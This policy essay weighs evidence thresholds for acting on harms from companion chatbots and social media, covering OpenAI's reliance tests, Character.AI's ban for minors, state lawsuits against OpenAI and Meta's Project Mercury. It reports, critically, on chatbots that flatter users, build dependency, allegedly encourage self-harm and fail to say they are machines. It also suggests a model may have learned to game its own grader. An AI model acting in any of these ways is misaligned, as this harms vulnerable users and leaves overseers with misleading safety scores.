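These episodes are a good reason to start with a modest estimate of the danger from any new medium, but they can't show that the next alarm is false. Other industries have made the opposite mistake. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The paper warns that a high standard of proof systematically biases policy towards harms that are easy to measure. For instance, slurs in a chatbot's replies are easier to measure than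 a gradual loss of friends.

Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch of New York University reject the high standard for a different reason in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026). They prefer to judge whether social media is safe for adolescents by the standard of civil courts, which ask only which side is probably right. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If Haidt and Rausch are wrong, they say, children will have waited until 16 to open an account for no good reason, whereas wrongly declaring social media safe would leave millions of children exposed to mental illness and abuse.

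Whether a product is safe for its users today is a different question from whether it caused a national decline in mental health over the past decade, though the two are often confused. Experiments run now can help answer the first question but cannot settle the second. A company deciding what to do about an affectionate chatbot doesn't need to know whether chatbots have made the whole country lonelier.

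Haidt and Rausch's reasoning supports a threshold below the civil one. "Probably right" is the correct standard when the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and they believe that failing to act on a real harm is far worse than acting needlessly. Their critics would reply that they have underestimated the harm a mistaken ban would do. Much of the dispute is about how bad each mistake would be, and the two sides can interpret the same decision differently. In 2019 the World Health Organization recommended limits on screen time for children under five. Mansfield and colleagues cite this as a revival of a rule that American paediatricians had dropped for lack of evidence. But a report for the British government, *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), explains that the WHO knew its evidence was poor and acted because it had found no sign that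 less sedentary screen time hurt anyone.

### When trials on individuals find little

Trials of social media often find small effects or none. Przybylski's side takes such results as a reason for restraint, but the trials may reveal little about effects on groups. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025), which Orben co-wrote, gives the example of a Facebook experiment during an American election. Some users could tell their friends that they had voted and see how many others had done so. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 among their friends. A trial that measured only the people who received the feature would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

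Trials in which people give something up have a further problem, hysteresis, which means that removing a cause doesn't necessarily undo its effect. Long-time users of a language app would lose little fluency if they stopped for a week, even if the app had taught them a lot. In an experiment on X, people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their political opinions, but people who switched the other way did not. If Ruth gave up her chatbot for a fortnight, she might still not go back to the running club.

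Short trials can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial might suggest that cigarettes are good for people. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that trials can also exaggerate effects, but they expect most of these problems to push estimates towards zero.

Someone could use this argument to dismiss any reassuring result. But while a small effect on individuals is compatible with a large effect on society, it isn't evidence of one. Anyone who suspects a collective harm should explain how it would spread from person to person and look for signs of that. It is also less obvious that harms would spread through a network with chatbots than with social media, since most chatbot conversations are private. Ruth's use may affect her colleagues because she stops asking them questions, but she doesn't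 pass the chatbot's replies on to thousands of followers.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend randomly assigning whole communities, as in the trial of entire offices described earlier, and checking whether different methods produce the same result. A trial, a panel survey and a natural experiment each rely on different assumptions, so if all three agree, a flaw in one of them is less likely to explain the result.

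### Who produces the evidence

Many of the researchers work for, or receive funding from, companies that their findings might hurt. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For 49 per cent, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. The paper itself revealed a tie in only 20 per cent of cases. Papers with ties got about twice as much attention, measured by citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents.

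A tie doesn't prove bias. Having written one paper with a Google employee counts as a tie, and one author's tie is enough to count the whole paper. Only 21 per cent of authors had a tie. The study's evidence on topics is more worrying, because companies would prefer scientists to study users' mistakes instead of the product's design. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. In research on mental health, though, the share of papers with ties was about what you'd expect by chance.

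*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can influence research without anyone cheating, by funding honest scientists whose methods tend to find nothing, without interfering in their work. Standards of proof can also shift. In one study of benefits to wellbeing, Meta's researchers treated any p-value below 0.1 as significant. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter test. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent (p = 0.015), but correcting for the number of outcomes raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers called the result non-significant. The correction is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, but a possible harm still had to pass a stricter test than a possible benefit.

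Przybylski and another of Mansfield's co-authors declare that they are contributing to a project between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, and say that Meta had no power of approval over their part in it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues criticise the project because researchers cannot ask what content teenagers saw, which is where Meta's own staff had found signs of harm. It would be unfair to dismiss Przybylski's arguments on these grounds, but a panel setting a threshold should ask what data a study's researchers were unable to see. It should ask the same about chatbot studies, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken part in major studies of their own products.

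Independent experts may draw on different evidence when they study the same question. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents, which reached different conclusions and shared less than 1 per cent of their sources. Asking a panel for "strong evidence" therefore does little to settle whether to act unless its members first agree which studies to read and how to judge them.

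### Where the two sides agree

Orben and Przybylski were among the 14 academics behind the British government's report. The report says research on children and smartphones is slow and often weak, scientists need better access to companies' data, and hours of use are a poor measure. It also says young people report both benefits and harms. Mansfield and colleagues want flexible, targeted rules instead of blanket bans, and Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues want trials of realistic changes to particular features. Orben is also cautious about bans. She told a parliamentary committee that there was not yet much evidence on how effective one would be, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s*.

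Both camps could therefore support a trial of a less affectionate chatbot. They differ more over what to do for everyone else while the trial runs. It helps to require stronger evidence for actions that are more burdensome or harder to reverse. The call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticise sets a high standard only for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues want the first rules to produce evidence, for example by making companies disclose more. These positions are compatible, because a duty to share data commits a government to much less than a ban does.

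### Acting now or waiting a year

An example with invented numbers shows how the losses from acting and from waiting determine the threshold. A unit could stand for money, distress or both. Suppose that if the affectionate chatbot is harmful and nobody acts, the loss will be 100. Removing the affection now causes a loss of 10 but prevents the loss of 100. Waiting a year settles whether the chatbot is harmful, but if it is, 25 of the 100 will already have been lost, and removing the affection will cause a loss of 40 because more people will have become attached.

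Acting now costs 10 whether or not the harm is real. Waiting costs 25 + 40 = 65 if the harm is real and nothing if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that the harm is real, the expected cost of waiting is 65 × *p*. Acting now is therefore better when *p* is above 10 / 65, or about 15 per cent. The company should act even though it thinks the chatbot is probably harmless, for the same reason that people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

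The threshold changes a great deal with the properties of the fix.

| Situation | Act now, harm real | Act now, no harm | Wait, harm real | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 10 | 65 | 15% |
| Company can reverse the fix and recover 6 | 10 | 4 | 65 | 7% |
| Fix does harm worth 20 | 30 | 30 | 65 | 46% |
| Fix prevents only a fifth of the loss | 90 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
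| A year of waiting teaches nothing | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10% |

In the second row, the company restores the affection after a year if it turns out to be harmless, and so recovers 6 of the 10. To learn whether it is harmless after removing it, the company has to let some users keep the old version for comparison. In the third row, the threshold triples just from assuming that the plainer chatbot deprives isolated people of comfort and that a year's research would have shown how to avoid this.

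In the fourth row, the fix prevents only a fifth of the loss, so acting now costs 10 + 80 = 90 when the harm is real. A year later, the same fix would cost 40 and save only 15, a fifth of the remaining 75, so nobody would make it and waiting would cost the full 100. Acting now is therefore better only when *p* is above 50 per cent. Suppose that members of a panel give estimates of *p* between 20 and 40 per cent. They could all recommend a fix that works fully without agreeing on a number, but none of them should recommend one that works this badly. They most urgently need to find out how well the fix works, which supports Orben and Matias's case for testing remedies early.

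In the last row, the company blocks research, so the question is no clearer after a year. If the probability of harm is below 53 per cent, the late fix would cost more than it could be expected to save, so nobody would make it, and the full loss of 100 would follow if the harm was real. The threshold for acting immediately therefore falls to 10 per cent. This justifies Orben and Matias's rule without any appeal to punishing companies, because waiting is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime.

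The probability of harm has to come from judgement. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the chance of harm is 95 per cent, because it doesn't reflect how plausible the harm was beforehand. Panel members could each write down an estimate before discussing it, so that the most confident speaker doesn't decide for everyone.

### Writing the decision down in advance

People who see the results before choosing a threshold can easily pick one that gives them the answer they wanted. A company or regulator can prevent this by deciding five things before the evidence arrives. For Ruth's chatbot, they might look like this.

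| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The outcome | Emotional dependence after twelve weeks, on a named questionnaire, among adults who live alone and have moved in the past three months |
| The threshold | The panel's median estimate is at least a 15 per cent chance that affection makes one more user in 50 dependent |
| The response | New users get the plainer version, except for volunteers in a trial, who get either version at random |
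| Who decides | Two researchers without ties to the company, two clinicians and three users, one of whom lives alone |
| When it lapses | After twelve months, unless the panel renews it |

The 15 per cent comes from the first row of the calculation, so a real panel would have to replace it with a figure based on its own estimates of harm. Applying the response to new users first limits the harm it can do, because they have no attachment to lose. The trial also produces the evidence the panel will need at the end of the year, if about 1,400 people use each version. A permanent change for existing users like Ruth would take something away from them, so the panel should set a higher threshold for it and write that down too.

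The company should supply the data and put its objections to the panel, but it shouldn't have a vote. The rule should specify what happens if the company doesn't supply the data. For example, the threshold could fall from 15 to 10 per cent after 60 days.

South Korea kept its gaming curfew for ten years, and an expiry date would have forced somebody to defend it sooner. The panel should therefore give the measure an expiry date and state what result would end it earlier. If the trial's confidence interval rules out a difference of 0.107 SD, the effect size the team chose earlier, the company may restore the affectionate version. An expiry date also gives the company a reason to stall, so if the company has withheld data that the panel needs, the measure should stay in force until it hands the data over.

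## How quickly findings have led to changes

How slow a response looks depends on which warning it is measured from. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot, but few people outside his family knew about the chatbot until his mother sued its maker in October. The fairest starting point is usually the day outsiders could first have known about a problem, although this understates the delay for any company that knew sooner.

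### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their first studies of emotional attachment to ChatGPT on 21 March 2025. In their joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025), they linked long daily use to worse outcomes, and OpenAI said it wanted "to stay ahead of emerging challenges". OpenAI had this signal from its own research before any state had sued a chatbot company.

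| Date | Event | Days since the studies |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2025 | OpenAI and MIT publish the studies | 0 |
| 2 May | OpenAI admits that its work on emotional reliance is not part of its launch checks | 42 |
| 7 August | GPT-5 becomes ChatGPT's default model | 139 |
| 26 August | The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sue OpenAI | 158 |
| 3 October | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to distress and attachment | 196 |
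| 27 October | OpenAI announces that emotional reliance will be a standard release test | 220 |

OpenAI admitted in May that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The admission came in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it had withdrawn within days.

Research and the lawsuit both seem to have contributed to OpenAI's changes. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which credited GPT-5 with progress on "avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". GPT-5 had come out almost three weeks earlier, so that work must have begun before the suit. The definitions behind the October test also built on OpenAI's earlier research. But OpenAI announced this release test for emotional reliance within 62 days of the suit, after announcing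 none in the 158 days between the studies and the suit. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and the press coverage sped up the test, though OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

Acting faster would also have been risky. The March summary also linked brief use of voice conversations to better wellbeing and long daily use to worse wellbeing. The researchers later withdrew their claim that the assigned version of ChatGPT made a difference. If OpenAI had restricted voice mode that spring, users would have lost some access to it because of a result that didn't hold up. Adding a release test was a safer first step, since a test based on a mistaken finding would take some staff time and perhaps delay a launch.

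### Whether OpenAI's changes worked

OpenAI measured the October update in three ways. An automated grader scored replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7 per cent for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6 per cent for the October one. OpenAI also estimated that the update cut bad replies in such conversations by about 80 per cent in real use. Clinicians who judged 507 replies for OpenAI found 42 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

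These results are hard to reconcile. On the automated test, the failure rate fell from 49.3 per cent for the August GPT-5 to 2.4 per cent for the new model, a drop of 95 per cent. The clinicians found a drop less than half as large, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August GPT-5. If the clinicians and the automated grader had been measuring the same thing, the clinicians should have found the larger drop.

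Part of the gap may come from the choice of conversations. Clinicians also disagreed about a quarter of the time, and inconsistent ratings tend to make any improvement look smaller. The model may also have learned to score well with the grader. OpenAI wrote definitions of good and bad replies, trained the model to follow them, and had another model grade it by the same definitions. If the definitions leave out something a psychologist would notice, it will be missing from both the training and the test. I trust the 42 per cent figure more than the 95 per cent, though OpenAI ran that comparison too.

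The later results have the same limitation. In 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT again, giving it short summaries of safety-relevant context. The company reported that safe replies improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others. It also reported that the update made little difference to the quality of everyday conversations.

Outside researchers have also found improvement. In Huang and colleagues' test of social behaviour, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, broke the rules in 27.2 per cent of checks, and GPT-6-Astra did so in 19.2 per cent that September. GPT-4o's rate works out at about 40 per cent, but it is a poor baseline because the test was built from rules that GPT-4o or one of two other old models had broken, which guaranteed GPT-4o a bad score. The fall between the two newer models is better evidence. It also appeared in conversations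 the researchers had kept private, so OpenAI can't have produced all of it by training on the public questions.

These figures all describe the model's replies. A model that tells Ruth she deserves friends as well as a chatbot would score well, but she might still talk to it every evening. To find out whether the update made people less dependent, OpenAI could have released it to a random half of its users a few weeks early and asked both halves the same questions about attachment. A few weeks might be too short to undo an attachment, but the comparison would at least have measured what the update was meant to change.

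### Chatbots and minors

The March 2025 studies could not have provided early warning of harm to minors, because both excluded people who said they were under 18. The early signs of that harm were deaths, lawsuits and leaked documents.

Setzer fell in love with a Character.AI character and spent days on end confiding in it, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

| Date | Response | Apparent trigger | Days since the Setzer suit |
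|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI tries to block sexual conversations with minors | The suit | 0 |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | Leaked Meta documents | 307 |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry | Press reports and lawsuits | 324 |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | Deaths and lawsuits | 356 |
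| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits and regulators | 372 |
| 25 November 2025 | The ban takes effect | | 399 |
| 8 January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI | Alleged self-harm by children | 443 |

Character.AI made its first change on the day Setzer's family sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then, it faced several lawsuits and pressure from regulators, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The ban took effect 21 months after Setzer's death.

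News reports on leaked Meta documents prompted the attorneys general's letter, which came within two weeks of the leak. The documents showed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*. The FTC then ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and monitor them after release. Such orders gather information and can lead to a report or a prosecution, but they don't themselves change a product.

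Research did little to prompt SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after the Setzer suit and two months before OpenAI and MIT published their findings. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. An early draft would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking, but legislators removed that clause, which addressed dependence most directly.

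Research has had more influence on the language of enforcement. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen companies to guard against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", a complaint that Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) paraphrases in its report on Kentucky's case. Researchers had called this behaviour sycophancy for years before a prosecutor did.

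### Whether the limits protected anyone

Neither Character.AI nor an outside group appears to have measured and published how the ban affected teenagers. Such a study would need to find out, among other things, how many under-18s still get in, since the ban depends on the company's ability to work out a user's age. The day after the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks.

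The other question is what happened to the teenagers who lost access. KQED reports that a bioethics professor at Berkeley feared some of them might harm themselves when Character.AI cut them off, and asked the state to issue a public warning. The company phased in the ban, limiting teenagers to two hours a day until it took full effect. That was a sensible precaution, but the company missed a chance to study the effects of losing access. If it had chosen each teenager's cutoff date at random within the same few weeks, researchers could have compared those already cut off with those still waiting. They could still compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, since the two groups are alike in most ways but only the older one may chat freely.

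California's law will produce some data, but only from July 2027, when operators must start reporting each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that chatbots have got better at detecting it, so the count won't show whether the law works. It would be easier to check whether users are told that the chatbot is a machine. Of the faults in Huang and colleagues' test, failing to tell users this when they seemed to think otherwise improved least in the models released in September 2026. GPT-6-Astra still failed 58.9 per cent of those checks. This doesn't prove that OpenAI is breaking the law, because Huang and colleagues saw only the chatbot's replies, and a company can put the required notice elsewhere on the screen.

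OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, a year after the Raine suit. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) describes stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17 in conversations about suicide, self-harm, romance and sex. The evidence on ChatGPT's alerts to parents is very thin. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on a blog critical of chatbots, cites a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately dangerous conversations. The alerts can evidently fail, but with only four accounts tested, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent.

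Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban took effect. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, then potential liabilities from lawsuits, so it would be wrong to conclude that protecting teenagers ruined the company. If nobody buys the platform, it will close, and adults will lose their chatbots too. Brinsa reports that one bidder offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users' chat histories, without asking the users for permission again. Those histories are the best evidence of whether the ban helped, but whoever ends up with them will have strong privacy reasons to delete them and little reason to give researchers access.

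### Eight states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Later that month, a coalition led by New York and California began investigating ChatGPT's effects on children, older people and other vulnerable users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, 414 days after the Raines did and 572 days after the first OpenAI and MIT studies.

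The eight states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. Most of the examples involve physical danger, such as encouraging suicide, violence or delusions, or giving bad medical advice. But the states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency, and they mention harm to critical thinking. These are interaction harms, but no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

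Suing over deception lets a state avoid the hardest scientific question. Iowa would need the trials and surveys described earlier to show that ChatGPT made a population lonelier, but it can show that OpenAI misled parents with the company's promises and evidence that the company knew better. The complaints draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own admissions about its autonomous agents. They may also make early detection harder, because a company's cautious lawyers may respond by discouraging it from doing or publishing research like OpenAI's attachment studies.

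OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and wanted rules for the whole industry. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, it also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity. That average does not rule out heavy use by some teenagers. If 2 per cent used ChatGPT for three hours a day and the other 98 per cent averaged about 11.6 minutes, the overall average would still be 15 minutes. OpenAI's own research found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group, so the company should publish the figures for that group.

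The suits against OpenAI have not yet produced a change with a measurable effect, and they may not for years. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares them to the litigation that 42 attorneys general began against Meta in 2023. Meta settled in August 2026, nearly three years later. On the same schedule, OpenAI would settle in the second half of 2029. OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many complaints about sycophancy, so a court may rule on behaviour that users no longer encounter.

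### Schools that acted before the evidence

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported.

Two months later, Education Week described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 (3 per cent) could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The Turkish experiment, in which hints did less damage than plain GPT-4, fits this pattern.

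The districts therefore acted without good evidence that a general ban would help. The existing evidence suggests that how pupils use AI matters more than how much they use it. A ban stops pupils from getting explanations from AI as well as ready-made essays. It is also hard to enforce at home, where pupils can still use their phones to have ChatGPT write their essays. *AI and social media bans won't make California kids safer online* (2026), a CalMatters opinion piece, argues more broadly that most bans on children's access lack evidence that they protect children.

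Schools had no better evidence for allowing chatbots than they have for banning them. A temporary ban is defensible for young children, who have years left to learn to use AI, if the district uses the time to find out what works. New York wasted an earlier chance to do this when it blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, about five weeks after the chatbot's release, and dropped the policy that May, too soon to see any effect on a year's learning. This time it could let randomly chosen middle schools use a chatbot that gives hints, keep the ban in the others, and give all the pupils the same exam without AI at the end of the year.

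Legislators are also moving faster than researchers. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and complained that many copy age checks and bans that had not worked in social media policy. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies. It prefers transparency and parental controls, but there is hardly any more evidence that those work. A state that passes any of these measures could require companies to introduce it in stages, so that someone can test whether it works.

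### Bodies meant to shorten the delay

Governments have begun running their own tests of how people use AI. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a programme called ARIA, which adds field testing to the usual checks of a model. In field tests, evaluators record what happens when ordinary people use an application under realistic conditions. ARIA's aims include assessing effects on society, but its pilot asked people to try chatbots that planned meals, suggested travel routes or discussed television series without spoiling the plot. Evaluators can use tasks like these to learn whether people trust wrong answers, but not whether they grow attached to a chatbot over months. The UK AI Security Institute has come closer to studying attachment, because its researchers helped run the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues.

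Laws that require AI companies to report incidents are mainly about catastrophes rather than social harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot could make a million people slightly lonelier over a year without its developer having to file a report. Even a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably fall outside the definition.

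A 72-hour deadline makes sense for reporting a stolen model, but growing dependence takes longer than three days to notice. A useful duty to report social harms could instead require companies to publish the same few figures every three months, such as the share of users who show signs of unusual attachment and how long those signs last, and to explain any change in how they measure them.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to admit four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. METR and Apollo are best known for studying whether models could act dangerously on their own or deceive their supervisors, and Goodfire examines models' inner workings. Transluce's work is the closest to social effects. Huang and colleagues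 note that its researchers trained a model to write realistic prompts that draw out rare behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to have a human body. None of the four is mainly known for following users over time.

Still, these assessors have a place inside the company, which most researchers who study attachment lack. OpenAI could extend the arrangement cheaply by adding a fifth team, of psychologists and statisticians, with the right to see A/B test results and to add questions about dependence. That team would need access to users' outcomes as well as to the models.

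### Why some responses were quick

| Response | Lag | Easy to undo? | Likely cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restores an earlier GPT-4o | Days after release | Yes | Small |
| Character.AI blocks sexual chats with minors | Same day as the suit | Yes | Small |
| OpenAI adds an emotional-reliance test | 220 days after its study | Yes | Staff time, possible delays |
| Character.AI bans open-ended chat for minors | 372 days after the suit | Yes, but users may have left | Young users |
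| Eight states sue OpenAI | 414 days after the Raine suit | Hard once a court has ruled | Potentially very large |

With so few cases, any pattern is tentative, but the quickest changes cost the companies little money and were easy to undo. OpenAI had the old version of GPT-4o ready to restore. Character.AI could add a filter without losing its young customers, but banning them from open-ended chat meant giving up part of its business.

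Responses were faster when outsiders could see more of the problem. The company held the best data in every case, so that alone can't explain the difference in speed. Anyone could post a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible business idea, but a screenshot of Ruth's chatbot being kind to her would alarm nobody. Only OpenAI could see how many people were growing attached, and the public could press for a response only after the company chose to publish or a family went to court.

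The delay in adding the emotional-reliance test is the hardest to excuse. The test required few resources and was easy to undo, and OpenAI had the evidence from the start, yet adding it took more than seven months. No one was obliged to act on the studies by a particular date. When a company publishes a study of harm among its own users, it could commit to announcing within 60 days which release test or product change will follow, or why none will. Under that commitment, OpenAI would have had to respond by 20 May 2025, three months before the Raines sued.

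## Adding protections after a technology has spread

OpenAI published what it learned about attachment to ChatGPT, but a company that finds signs of harm in its own product can also keep them secret. American school districts accuse Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of doing this in 2020.

### Project Mercury

The accusation became public in November 2025, when the districts' lawyers filed an unredacted brief. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists had worked with the survey company Nielsen on a study, code-named Project Mercury, of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week without it, people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others.

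The districts allege that Meta then called off further work, published nothing, and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher allegedly insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were bad and kept quiet. The districts also say Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The districts' lawyers chose these quotations to support their case, and the underlying documents were not public at the time.

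Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that Meta stopped it because it failed to overcome them. Stone said the pilot showed only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" without it, as quoted in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025).

Expectation effects are a problem here, as they were in the trial of giving up AI. The economist Matthew Gentzkow told Owen (2024) that "we don't have a sugar pill for Facebook". In a much larger trial before the 2020 US election, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 SD more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. Both groups took a break, which should reduce the difference in their expectations. The direction of the effect found in Mercury was therefore probably right, though a one-week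 pilot may have exaggerated its size.

Stone's explanation is a weaker reason to stop. People may believe Facebook is bad for them because it is, so an improvement among them doesn't prove that their expectations caused it. Meta could also run a trial that outsiders can't, by recruiting people who agree to unspecified changes, quietly cutting notifications for half of them, and surveying everyone a month later. Few people would expect to feel better because of a change they hadn't noticed.

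If the districts are right, Meta had a warning in 2020, five years before the public did. That was already late, since Facebook was 16 years old and had more than two billion users. The warning could still have changed what Meta did next, but only Meta's employees had seen it, and the company would lose money by acting on it.

### Safety tools that few teenagers used

Meta added protections to Instagram, including "Take a Break", which prompts a ten-minute pause once a session passes a set length. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, had the job of measuring how many teenagers used it. He told a jury in August 2026 that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up features of this kind, according to Stanciuc's *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026).

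Teenagers had to find the tool and switch it on. Someone proposed turning it on by default, but Volichenko testified that Meta refused because the change would probably hurt its core metrics. Leaders feared having to explain a large fall in use to their own bosses. A tool used by only 0.2% of teenagers can do almost nothing for teenagers as a whole. Even if it improved its users' wellbeing by half a standard deviation, which would be a remarkable result, average wellbeing among teenagers would rise by 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 SD.

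Other tools failed even when people used them. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer and whistleblower, worked with academics and campaign groups to test 47 of Instagram's safety tools. They set up test accounts and tried to get round each protection. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, nine worked with limitations, and only eight worked as Meta described. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and spent less time on Instagram at night.

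The testers had campaigned against Meta, so their ratings deserve some caution, especially where "ineffective" was a matter of judgement. Test accounts can show whether a blocked word still gets through, but not how many teenagers it would have hurt. In court the following year, a witness went further, saying that some of the tools were "designed to fail", according to Digital Journal's *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026). The testimony about Take a Break supports a less sinister explanation, in which staff built a protection and the company then declined to pay to make it work.

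### The 2026 trials

American courts gave Meta a stronger reason to pay. On 24 March 2026, it lost a case in New Mexico over its failure to protect young users from predators and was ordered to pay $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. More than 2,000 similar cases were pending, according to This Was News' *News on March 26, 2026* (2026). An award of $6 million in each would total more than $12 billion. The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

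The jurors in Los Angeles had to decide whether compulsive use was a substantial factor in one person's depression and anxiety. Their answer matters financially, but it isn't evidence of how social media affects the average teenager, which scientists dispute.

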